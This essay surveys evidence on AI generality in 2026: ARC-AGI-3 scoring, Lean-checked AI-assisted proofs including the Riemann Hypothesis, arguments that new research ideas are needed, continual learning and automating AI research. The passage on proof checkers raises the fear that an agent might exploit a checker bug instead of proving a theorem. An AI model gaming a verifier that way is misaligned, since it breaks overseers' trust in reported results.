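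ARC-AGI-3 scores measure efficiency as well as success. For each level an agent completes, ARC Prize divides a human baseline's number of actions by the agent's and squares the result. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The models of March 2026 could therefore have completed some levels and still scored below 1%. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness and much higher in a harness that preserved its private reasoning.

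ARC Prize keeps the final test puzzles hidden, so models can't have memorised the answers. But developers can still train on the public puzzles and others like them. The version of o3 that first did well on ARC-AGI-1 had trained on most of the public training puzzles. In December 2024 it scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used far more computing power. ARC Prize later noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the test's standard colours in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. That suggests its training data included a good deal of ARC material.

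People who doubt that the scores show generality can point out that whenever the format changed, models that had done well on one version scored close to zero on the next. A person who is good at the grid puzzles would presumably also make some progress on the games. Those who see the scores as a sign of generality can point to how quickly they rose again after each change. Models took five years to come near human scores on ARC-AGI-1 but only about a year on ARC-AGI-2, and the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months.

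Faster recovery could mean that models have become better at learning new things, or that companies now start training for a test as soon as it appears. The first score after a format change is better evidence of how models handle unfamiliar problems than any later score, because developers have had no time to prepare. By that measure, the models of March 2026 were poor at unfamiliar games. Astra has had no equivalent test, because ARC-AGI-3 had been public for months before Astra was released. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and its definition of AGI covers far more than the skills these games require.

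### Problems that nobody had solved

No developer can train a model on the answer to an open mathematical problem. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had for the first time settled a fairly well-known open problem, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture, concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. In September, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and are the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 6 October, it published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model.

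Counts of the discoveries in those manuscripts differ. Understanding AI reports 706 significant results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta Magazine* report that gives 377 and says most came from a single prompt. OpenAI accompanied many of the manuscripts with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument, and warned that the others could contain errors. In mid-November the mathematician Kevin Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run the strictest checks on many of the Lean proofs. A list of solved problems also leaves out the failures, so it can't show how likely the model is to solve an open problem that somebody else picks.

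Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that one could reasonably suspect earlier successes were famous problems that happened to be easy for AI, but that this doesn't explain the Riemann Hypothesis, which people had named in advance as a test.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

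and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. Riemann proposed in 1859 that, apart from some well-understood exceptions at the negative even numbers, every value of s for which ζ(s) = 0 has a real part of exactly 1/2. These zeros determine how far the number of primes can stray from a smooth estimate. Up to one million there are 78,498 primes, and the estimate is too high by about 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error for any large x is less than √x × ln(x)/(8π), which is about 550 when x is a million.

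On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It also covers the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis for a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. He published only about 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper.

### What the checks established

A proof in Lean can mislead people even if the computer reports no errors. Buzzard had published a list of four questions to ask about any such proof eight days earlier, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers them in turn:

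1. *Does the formal statement match the famous problem?* The statement comes from Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, where experts had already vetted it.
2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. *Does the code prove that statement and not a similar one?* Two independent tools compared the theorem that Alpöge had proved with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
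4. *Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean?* Several separately written programs checked it, including two that come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false one.

Individual mathematicians confirmed parts of this. Sutherland (2026), at MIT, reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so Alpöge had not added an extra assumption. Rubinstein (2026) reports the same result in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, from a separate run at the University of Waterloo, where a second checker accepted all 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on.

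The fourth question became more pressing during 2026. Breitner (2026) wrote one of the two proven checkers and tells its story in *Riemann con leche*. He says that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that some people feared an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. He had not seen an agent try this unless asked to.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, and Rubinstein found that six checkers accepted it. By any ordinary standard, the theorem is proved. But according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, requires a solution to appear in a suitable publication and win general acceptance, followed by a wait of at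 least two years.

The proof has been checked more thoroughly than people have understood it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Terence Tao (2026) ranked it last of three AI-assisted results from the same day by how well people had digested them. Alpöge had said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later called this a joke. Rubinstein's guide, a 265-page draft written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the argument for the original hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical language, none of which it fully proves. Two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, also relied heavily on AI, and Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that no independent reader has reviewed either in full.

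A Lean check of one proof also does not verify a different proof of the same theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, whose paper Torres describes, found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the written proof. Lean may have confirmed the theorem without checking the written argument. Alpöge's release had no written argument, so it could not have this problem.

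### What Alpöge supplied and what Claude supplied

Almost everything known about the division of labour comes from Alpöge's four-page statement. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and nobody outside the company has been able to check his account against a record of the work.

He began from a method that Sergei Stepanov had used in 1969 to prove a similar result in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. A non-zero polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. Constructing one that vanishes m times at each of N points therefore shows that N is at most d/m. Calculus makes repeated zeros easy to detect in polynomials, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent.

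Alpöge says that he was combining two ideas from a simplified version of the problem and guided the work to a setting where they might apply in full. The substitute for repeated zeros was a long chain of mathematical transformations called theta lifts. Claude proposed the length of the chain, one of dozens of steps that Alpöge says amazed him. He writes that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* adds that he admits he isn't yet expert in the parts Claude worked out and his description of them "might make zero sense".

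An earlier machine result also contributed. Mowshowitz notes that Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October, with an OpenAI announcement about Stepanov's method, and ends on 16 November, when the general proof was complete. Also on 6 October, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that mathematicians saw as a step towards the full hypothesis.

The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge's partnership with Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a press report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. In the same report, Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Conrad's objection is about mathematical standards, but it also bears on what Claude contributed. If Alpöge doesn't understand parts of the argument, he can't have supplied them,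 which supports the claim that Claude produced them. Alpöge chose the problem, supplied the starting method and brought an expert's sense of where to look.

A result from August involved less expert steering. Anthropic says that Claude was asked to work on the Riemann Hypothesis and failed to prove it, but raised the share of zeros known to satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. The resulting paper, whose sole author is Claude (2026), credits Claude with the argument and its verification, and Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Two Anthropic mathematicians, including Alpöge, later studied the result and put it in context.

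The Riemann proof was new to everyone but its ingredients were not, so whether it counts as reasoning about something unfamiliar depends on whether the ingredients have to be new too. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta* that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Claude had presumably read much of it. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford said the quasi-Riemann proof combined many things "that people had toyed with", but at first glance he thought the ideas in the full proof were quite different.

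Nearly all human mathematics also recombines earlier work, so using familiar ideas is hardly a reason to discount a proof. It does limit what the proof implies about AGI. On Chollet's scale, this result is strong evidence of broad generalisation within mathematics, but it provides little evidence about extreme generalisation to entirely new kinds of task.

### Unfamiliar tasks and messy ones

Models can struggle with open-ended work even in fields they know thoroughly, such as AI research, which suggests that novelty may not be their main obstacle. In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the resulting studies and rejected both. A further run with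 GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar result. This is only two cases, and researchers who have already answered a question may judge a different approach too harshly. Still, the agents evidently knew how to program and run experiments, so the weakness lay in other parts of the research.

This supports separating checkable tasks from messy ones, as Marcus did when he discounted progress in programming and mathematics. Lean can check whether each step of a proof is valid, and a model can try again as often as its budget allows, but no program can check whether an agent's study is worth publishing. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

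KellyBench, a test from the start-up General Reasoning, complicates that division. Agents receive football statistics and past betting odds, then bet on matches throughout a simulated season of the English Premier League. A program can score the result perfectly by counting the money left at the end. But every leading model that General Reasoning tested in early 2026 lost money on average, and some went bankrupt.

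The test takes its name from the Kelly formula, a standard rule for how much to stake:

f = p − (1 − p)/b

- f is the fraction of the remaining money to bet.
- p is the chance of winning.
- b is the profit on each pound staked if the bet wins.

Any leading model can reproduce this formula, but applying it well requires a good estimate of p. Suppose an agent estimates that it has a 55% chance of winning at even odds, where b is 1. Under the formula, it should stake 10% of its money. If the true chance is 50% and the agent repeats the mistake for 380 bets, one for every match of the season, it will typically end with about 15% of its starting money.

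The agent also learns very little from the results of its bets. A skilled bettor who wins 51% of even-odds bets, staking the same amount each time, would still lose money in about a third of seasons, so a winning or losing run doesn't prove whether a strategy is good. In Lean, by contrast, a rejected step is certainly wrong, and the model gets that feedback before building on the step. The useful distinction may therefore be how quickly and reliably a task reveals mistakes, rather than whether someone can score it at the end. Beating a betting market is also hard for people, and most professionals would probably lose money too, so KellyBench is a demanding test of general ability.

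A case from history research fits this account. In a report carried by AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a professor says that GPT-6.2 Astra, a model OpenAI released in November, identified the creator of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808 in 22 minutes, with very little prompting, and found a new archival source along the way. The search was open-ended, and nobody could have written a program in advance to score it. But each clue could confirm or rule out a candidate, and a historian could check the answer afterwards. Because this is a single success that the professor chose to report, it doesn't show how often such searches fail.

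Models still do worse on unfamiliar tasks even when the answers can be checked, as the scrambled planning problems and the first ARC-AGI-3 scores show. Low scores on such tasks have tended to rise within a year or so, once developers could train on similar ones. Developers have less to train on for messy tasks, so there is less reason to expect the same improvement there.

However, the comparison between mathematics and open-ended work is limited because the failures come from older models than the successes. Opus 4.8 and the models in KellyBench predate the systems that produced the October and November results. An expert also chose the direction of the Riemann proof for weeks, while the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to make many of those choices themselves. Rerunning the same research questions on the newest models, with and without an expert's guidance, would show how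 much of the difference comes from the kind of task and how much from the model or the person directing it.

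## The argument that new research ideas are still needed

Some researchers think language models do badly at open-ended work because they lack abilities that nobody yet knows how to build. If so, the pace of progress towards AGI depends mainly on new research ideas and the work of testing them, more than on scale alone. This is the research-bottleneck view. As an argument, it runs:

1. Past jumps in AI needed new ideas as well as more computing power.
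2. Present systems still lack some abilities that AGI requires.
3. More pretraining, more reinforcement learning and better tools will not supply those abilities.
4. So AGI has to wait for new ideas.

The second premise depends partly on the definition of AGI, since being unable to learn after training matters more under Chollet's definition than under the one in OpenAI's charter. The third premise is the hardest to test, because a failure in this year's models does not show that next year's will fail too.

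### Ideas and computing power in past advances

The best-known recent statement of this view is in an interview that Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever* in November 2025. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. He also helped create AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the boom in neural networks. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research, when people tried many things to see what worked, and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. In the age of scaling, companies could rely on getting a better model by pretraining with more data and computing power, which made it a low-risk investment. He thinks the field is now returning to an age of research, "just with big computers", and that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything.

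Sutskever supported the first premise by pointing out how little computing power the decisive experiments used. AlexNet ran on two graphics chips. The paper that introduced the transformer used no more than 64 chips from 2017 in any experiment, which he equated to about two of today's. Patel objected that the transformer became standard only after people had tested it at increasingly large scales, and asked how a company with 50 ideas and less computing power than its rivals would know which was the next transformer. Sutskever agreed about the history, but said his company had enough computing power to convince itself and others.

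Hans Gundlach and colleagues found evidence for Patel's side in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They estimated how much inventions between 2012 and 2023 had reduced the computing power needed to train a model. Most of the reduction they could explain came from replacing an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the transformer. That advantage grew with the amount of computing power, so a small experiment would have understated it.

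Reasoning models also needed both. Developers had to find a new method, and they then got much of the gain by spending far more on it. So the first premise is true, but it doesn't show which of the two is now scarcer.

### Who holds the view

Sutskever thinks the main weakness of current models is generalisation. "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," he told Patel, and he expects progress from current methods to continue for a while and then taper off. He says he has ideas about what is missing but can't discuss them because of competition between companies, so outsiders can't judge them.

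Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that larger language models alone would never reach human level, according to Fortune (2025). He wants systems that learn how the physical world behaves and plan with that knowledge. At the end of 2025 he left Meta to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that pursues this approach.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, mainly objects that language models stop learning. He considers them a dead end, according to the episode description of his September 2025 interview with Patel, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025). In 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. They are a little milder in an interview from that year, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton puts language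 models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, and Javed says any amount of pretraining is fine as long as the model keeps learning afterwards.

François Chollet changed his assessment of the models more than he changed his theory. When o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, he called it a breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. But he took the result as confirmation that enlarging the models of 2019 to 2023 would not have been enough and that further progress depended on new ideas. A few weeks later he announced Ndea, a company that combines neural networks with automatic searches for programs.

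Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that it would take about a decade to make AI agents work properly, partly because they can't learn continually. In January 2026 he wrote that within a few weeks he had gone from writing about 80% of his code himself to having agents write about 80% of it. This doesn't contradict his estimate, because he could correct the agents' mistakes as they worked.

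Four of these five researchers founded companies on the premise that the largest developers are missing something, so they have a financial interest in being right. The developers that rely on scaling have the opposite interest. Neither interest is much evidence of who is correct, and each claimed gap can be examined separately.

### Learning after training

A person in a new job gets better at it for years, but a language model's parameters stay fixed once its developer releases it, however many conversations it has. With continual learning, a model would keep learning while people use it. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton finds it absurd to claim that a system could have a PhD's expertise when it no longer learns at all.

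If developers keep adjusting a model's parameters, the new training tends to damage old knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A toy model shows how this happens. It multiplies each of two inputs by its own parameter and adds the results. Its parameters are 3 and 0, and it has correctly learned to give 3 for the inputs (1, 0). Now it has to learn to give 5 for (1, 1), but it gives 3. Ordinary training would raise both parameters by 1, to 4 and 1, which corrects the new answer but changes the answer for (1, 0) to 4. Raising only the second parameter, to 2, would make both answers right.

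Sutton's proposed method for preventing forgetting generalises that last step. Each parameter would get its own step size, which sets how far one example can move it, and the system would learn the step sizes too. Parameters that hold established knowledge would then hardly move. He would combine this with continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps introducing new units with random parameters so that the network can keep learning.

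The published evidence for continual backprop concerns networks becoming worse at learning new tasks, rather than forgetting old ones. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of image apart. With ordinary training, accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% for an early one to 77% for the 2,000th. Continual backprop largely prevented that decline, but this does not show that a large language model could keep its old knowledge. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable", but he says he hopes to have the full method in the next couple of years. Javed adds that developers could not apply the method to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch.

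Current systems rely on substitutes, mainly text. An agent can reread earlier parts of a conversation, keep notes and save files for later. This can work very well within a single job, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness preserved its reasoning. Over longer periods, the text no longer fits in the context. If an office worker reads and hears 20,000 words a day, a context of one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, would hold less than two months of the worker's experience. Notes can compress that experience, but some skills are hard to write down. Javed mentions people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first can't walk. They learn to walk again by watching their feet, but this takes two or three years of practice, so a written reminder to look down wouldn't be enough.

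Some developers do update parameters after release. Javed cites Cursor, a programming software company that gathers data from many users and periodically retrains its code-completion model on all of it. He accepts this as continual learning but considers it inefficient. A user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data, and most tasks don't have thousands of users to learn from.

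Another substitute for learning directly from experience would be for a model to arrange its own training. When it met an unfamiliar kind of work, it could write practice problems, mark its attempts and run reinforcement learning on the results. This would be slower and clumsier, but it might do until someone solved the underlying problem. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues tried a simple version. They used reinforcement learning to teach a model to rewrite passages as useful training material. The model trained on this material and then answered questions without seeing the passage. It answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passage alone. But as it trained on one passage after another, it gradually did worse on questions about earlier ones.

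Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is vastly more complicated than any program that imitates it. Javed makes a more practical objection, asking who would produce the synthetic data if all the engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic went on holiday. He gives the example of a drone that steers by echolocation, like a bat. Engineers would have to work out what its training data should look like, unless it learned from its own flights. His interviewer, Sonya Huang, replied that developers can see from the results which data improved a model, and that several self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulators. Javed answered that engineers had built those simulators and had to correct them whenever they differed too much from real roads.

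Javed's objection is strong for drones and for most messy tasks. It is weaker in mathematics and programming, where software can discard bad training data automatically. It would weaken further if AI systems took over the engineers' work.

### Learning from few examples

A 13-year-old has typically heard fewer than 100 million words. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 10,000 times as many words, and later models have trained on much more. Language models therefore seem far less sample-efficient than people, meaning that they learn far less from each example.

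Sutskever illustrates the difference with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and he thinks language models are like a more extreme version of the first. He suspects that developers make this worse by choosing reinforcement learning tasks similar to the benchmarks they want to do well on. That could explain how a model with excellent scores can introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

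One objection is that evolution has already prepared people to see, move and perhaps speak. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which could help explain why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. But our ancestors did not write programs or prove theorems. If people also learn to do these things quickly and reliably, he argues, they probably have a better general method of learning, which an artificial system could in principle use. He allows that the brain may also do more computation than researchers think, which would make the method harder to copy.

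Pretraining uses an enormous amount of text, but the finished model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. If pretraining corresponds to evolution as well as childhood, learning from the prompt is the fairer comparison with how an adult learns. Sutskever sees some similarity between pretraining and both evolution and childhood, but doubts that it has a real human equivalent.

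Models improved a great deal on the second kind in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 scores partly measure how quickly a player works out a new game. If Astra had done equally well on every level, its 62.7% in the Standard harness would mean it needed about 1.26 times as many moves as the human baseline. It used few moves but a lot of costly thinking, and developers had had months to train on similar games. Even so, the claim that such models need thousands of attempts at every new task can no longer be defended.

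Patel also points out that a senior researcher can teach a junior one by talking to them and showing them some code, without designing a reward for each lesson. Current training requires developers to build the tasks and the scoring, and a prompt that explains a good researcher's habits makes no lasting change to the model. This difference overlaps with the problem of continual learning. Move counts can't measure it, and the evidence from games has little bearing on it.

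### Planning and models of the world

A world model predicts the results of an agent's actions. Hierarchical planning breaks a large aim into smaller ones. For example, flying to another city includes getting to the airport, which includes leaving the house, which includes finding the keys. If there are ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, an agent that considers every sequence must consider 10^20. An agent that knows four intermediate goals five steps apart must consider only 4 × 10^5, or 400,000, but finding useful intermediate goals is the difficult part.

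Javed argues that no AI system has learned a model of its world and then planned with it using abstractions it discovered for itself. Sutton says that AI can plan when people supply the rules, as in board games or mathematical proofs, but that nobody has built a system that learns a model of its world and plans with it at all. Sutton's claim is too strong, because in 2019 DeepMind's MuZero learned to predict the consequences of moves in chess, Go and video games without being given the rules, and used those predictions to plan. Javed's is easier to defend, because MuZero considered one move at a time and had no concept like "get to the airport".

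LeCun's alternative to language models is to train models on video to predict an abstract description of what comes next, since predicting every pixel would waste computation on details such as the movement of leaves. Meta trained V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, this way on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot arm using the model could then pick up and move objects in unfamiliar laboratories. It chose each action by comparing the predicted results of possible actions with a picture of the goal. This was planning with a learned model, but only for short, simple tasks.

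The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025) gives a reason to think that text isn't enough. Its chapter on embodied AI (AI with a body in a real environment) argues that an agent can't learn how to act only by reading or watching. An agent that acts can test its beliefs about cause and effect and correct them. But the chapter says a body is sufficient for this ability, not strictly necessary, and it sees no intrinsic obstacle to human-level embodied agents.

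Language models in a scaffold can already run such tests on a computer. Astra wrote programs for the ARC-AGI-3 maze game, including one that checked its predictions, and these were in effect a world model that it could correct from experience. Chains of thought and to-do lists provide a form of hierarchical planning, and GPT-5 roughly matched a conventional planning program on undisguised problems. These examples are strong evidence that language models can do some planning and modelling, but weaker evidence that they can do so in the physical world, or in work where an agent learns only after months that its plan was bad.

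Sutskever identifies one part of that last problem. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing until it finishes an attempt and receives a score. A value function estimates along the way how well the attempt is going, as a chess player who has just lost a piece knows that something went wrong. With a good value function, a model that gives up on an approach after 1,000 steps could immediately learn not to try it next time. Sutskever expects value functions to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but he says that anything they can do can be done without them, only more slowly.

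That concession matters for the third premise because, if an idea only saves time and computing power, a company can spend money instead, at least up to a point. The research-bottleneck view holds only if there are gaps that no affordable amount of money would close. Of the three gaps discussed here, lasting learning from a single stream of experience is the best candidate, because its substitutes have clear weaknesses that larger models have not removed.

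### What the AAAI survey asked

People who think AGI still requires new research ideas often cite a survey in the AAAI report, in which 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The Decoder reports that 475 people took part, 67% of them in academia and 53% in North America. The survey accompanied the work of 24 AI researchers between summer 2024 and spring 2025.

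The 76% does not necessarily describe all 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer questions about. Only 31%, or about 147 people, answered the questions on embodied AI, and the report warns that they were self-selected. The share who answered was 36% for AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality* chapter.

The wording can also be read in different ways. "Current AI approaches" covers more than language models, and it is unclear whether people in early 2025 would have included reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which had only just become prominent. Someone who gave scaling a 30% chance of success could call it unlikely. Respondents weren't asked what else would be needed, so one who expected a few ordinary improvements to be enough could give the same answer as one who thought it would take another discovery as important as the transformer. The survey is good evidence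 that many academic researchers doubted pure scaling in early 2025, but it can't show how far away they thought the missing ideas were, or what they would say after the results of 2026.

### Failed predictions and the bitter lesson

Claims about what language models will never do have often been wrong. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* mentions an argument, made as recently as 2020, that no pure language model would ever reliably complete the sentence "Three plus five equals". It notes that critics repeatedly name a task that models can't do, and the next version does it. The same has since happened with disguised planning problems and the ARC puzzles.

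This record of failed predictions is a good reason to distrust a claim that a particular task will remain impossible. It is weaker evidence about how models learn, since their parameters still do not change during use. Some of the predictions also failed because researchers had found new methods. Chain of thought and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards were new ideas, so a defender of the research-bottleneck view can cite them as support, as Chollet did with o3. But if every success is taken to show that a new idea was needed and every failure that one is missing, no result could count against the view. To make it testable, its defenders have to specify in advance which ability will stay out of reach and which methods count as "more of the same".

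Sutton himself supplied the most famous argument for relying on computing power. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* looks back over 70 years of AI research in fields such as chess, Go and speech recognition. Researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, but in the long run those programs lost to general methods that improved with more computation, especially search and learning. People who favour scaling often quote the essay as if it meant that clever ideas don't matter.

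In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton rejects that reading. He says researchers do need sophisticated algorithms, but ones that improve with computation and do not depend on human input. He considers language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They succeeded because they made it possible to use an enormous amount of computation. But they learned from human-written text, which is limited, so he expects human knowledge eventually to hold them back, as it did earlier programs.

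Reinforcement learning weakens the second half of that argument, since models now also learn from attempts that no person wrote. They depend less on human input but still need it, because people choose most of the tasks and rewards. The bitter lesson is therefore compatible with either side. It favours ideas that let a system use more computation, but it doesn't settle whether the field already has all the ideas of that kind that it needs.

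### How a missing idea would change the dates

Someone who thinks AGI needs new research ideas could still expect it soon. The missing idea might take decades to find, but it might also make much smaller systems powerful, as a commenter under the 2024 LessWrong post argued. Better sample efficiency, for example, could greatly reduce the computation needed for training. Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 operations. A method that learned as much from a hundredth of the text, with a network of the same size, would need about 6 × 10^21. A single Nvidia H100 chip, introduced in 2022, could do that in roughly half a year at typical speeds.

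The largest companies could apply the same method with hundreds of thousands of chips that they had already bought for other purposes. The longer an idea took to arrive, the more computing power would be ready and the larger the sudden jump might be. Rivals would probably follow soon. Sutskever thinks that even if a company kept its method secret, others would see from its success that something different was possible and start trying to work out how.

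When Patel asked how long it would take to build a system that learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman, Sutskever said 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045 counting from the interview. So even a leading advocate of the view that something fundamental is missing thinks such a system could arrive by the end of the decade.

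## Whether AI can supply the missing research

If AGI requires new ideas, AI systems might help find them. A model that is good at programming and machine learning could help researchers work out how models can keep learning after release, even if it can't keep learning itself. Narrow skill at research could then produce the generality that present systems lack. This approach would fail if finding those ideas takes the abilities that are missing. It could also partly succeed, with people supplying the ideas and AI greatly speeding up the rest of the work.

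### Which parts of research AI can do

Suppose a team at an AI company wants a model to remember what it learned last week. The work has four parts:

- **Choosing questions:** deciding what causes the forgetting and which of twenty possible remedies to try first.
- **Coding:** building the remedy into the training software.
- **Running experiments:** training models with and without the remedy, and restarting runs that crash.
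- **Judging results:** deciding whether an improvement is real and whether it would hold in a much larger model.

Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. However, METR reported in March 2026 that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent agents' contributions that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark.

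Agents can also run experiments. They start jobs themselves and hand hours of work to other agents, and in the study by Kirgis and colleagues they did all the engineering. They can prepare a training run faster and notice sooner that it has failed, but the chips still take just as long to complete the run.

People still do most of the work of choosing questions and judging results. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, and only slightly by contributing entirely on its own.

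The NanoGPT speedrun covers the parts of AI research that are easiest to automate. It is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Competitors cut the time from 45 minutes in 2024 to under 3 minutes in 2025. The task never changes and results are timed, so this is about as checkable as AI research gets. Yet when Bingchen Zhao and colleagues gave agents the code for one record in June 2025 and asked them to reproduce the next, the agents struggled even with detailed hints. By April 2026, agents were contributing to the competition itself, and METR was classifying which improvements came from agents and which from people.

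Such comparisons depend on the budget. With $100 to spend, an agent might take ten seconds off the record, while a human expert would barely have read the code. With $100,000, the agent might run out of useful ideas while a human team was still finding them. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two do equally well. It is like the time horizon, but measured in money. If it rises from one generation of models to the next, agents are becoming competitive on larger projects. But even a very high expenditure horizon in the speedrun would reveal little about whether an agent could choose a question worth spending $100,000 on.

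### What the unautomated part costs

If AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest as it was, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI speeds up 80 days of the work tenfold. Those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 days and is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up can't exceed 5 times.

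Once the project is down to 28 days, the human part makes up 71% of it. Doubling the speed of the automated part again saves only 4 days, while halving the human part saves 10. This is one reason AI companies care so much about automating the choice of experiments, which was a small part of the work when people wrote all the code.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves programs by trial and selection, sped up one operation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23%. That operation took only about a twentieth of the training time, so overall training became about 1% faster.

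The formula can be too pessimistic over longer periods because it is based on a fixed mixture of work, and researchers change what they do. When code becomes easy to produce, a team can write a better simulator and skip some experiments, or test three remedies instead of debating which one to test. Under the formula, research can also accelerate a great deal while people still do a fifth of it. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 partly for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

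### When progress speeds itself up

The arithmetic so far treats AI as a tool of fixed quality. If the research produces better AI, which then does more research, the speed-up might keep growing. Economists have a simple model of research for this, which goes back to work by Charles Jones in the 1990s:

growth rate of A = R^λ · A^(−β)

- A is the level of the technology. Here it is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a company can get out of a given amount of computing power.
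- R is the research effort.
- λ (lambda) measures how well extra effort pays off. It is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how much harder further improvements become as A rises.

With a fixed number of human researchers, R stays the same and A^(−β) shrinks, so growth slows. This effect can be strong. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

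Now suppose that AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Up to a constant, the equation becomes

growth rate of A = A^λ · A^(−β) = A^(λ − β)

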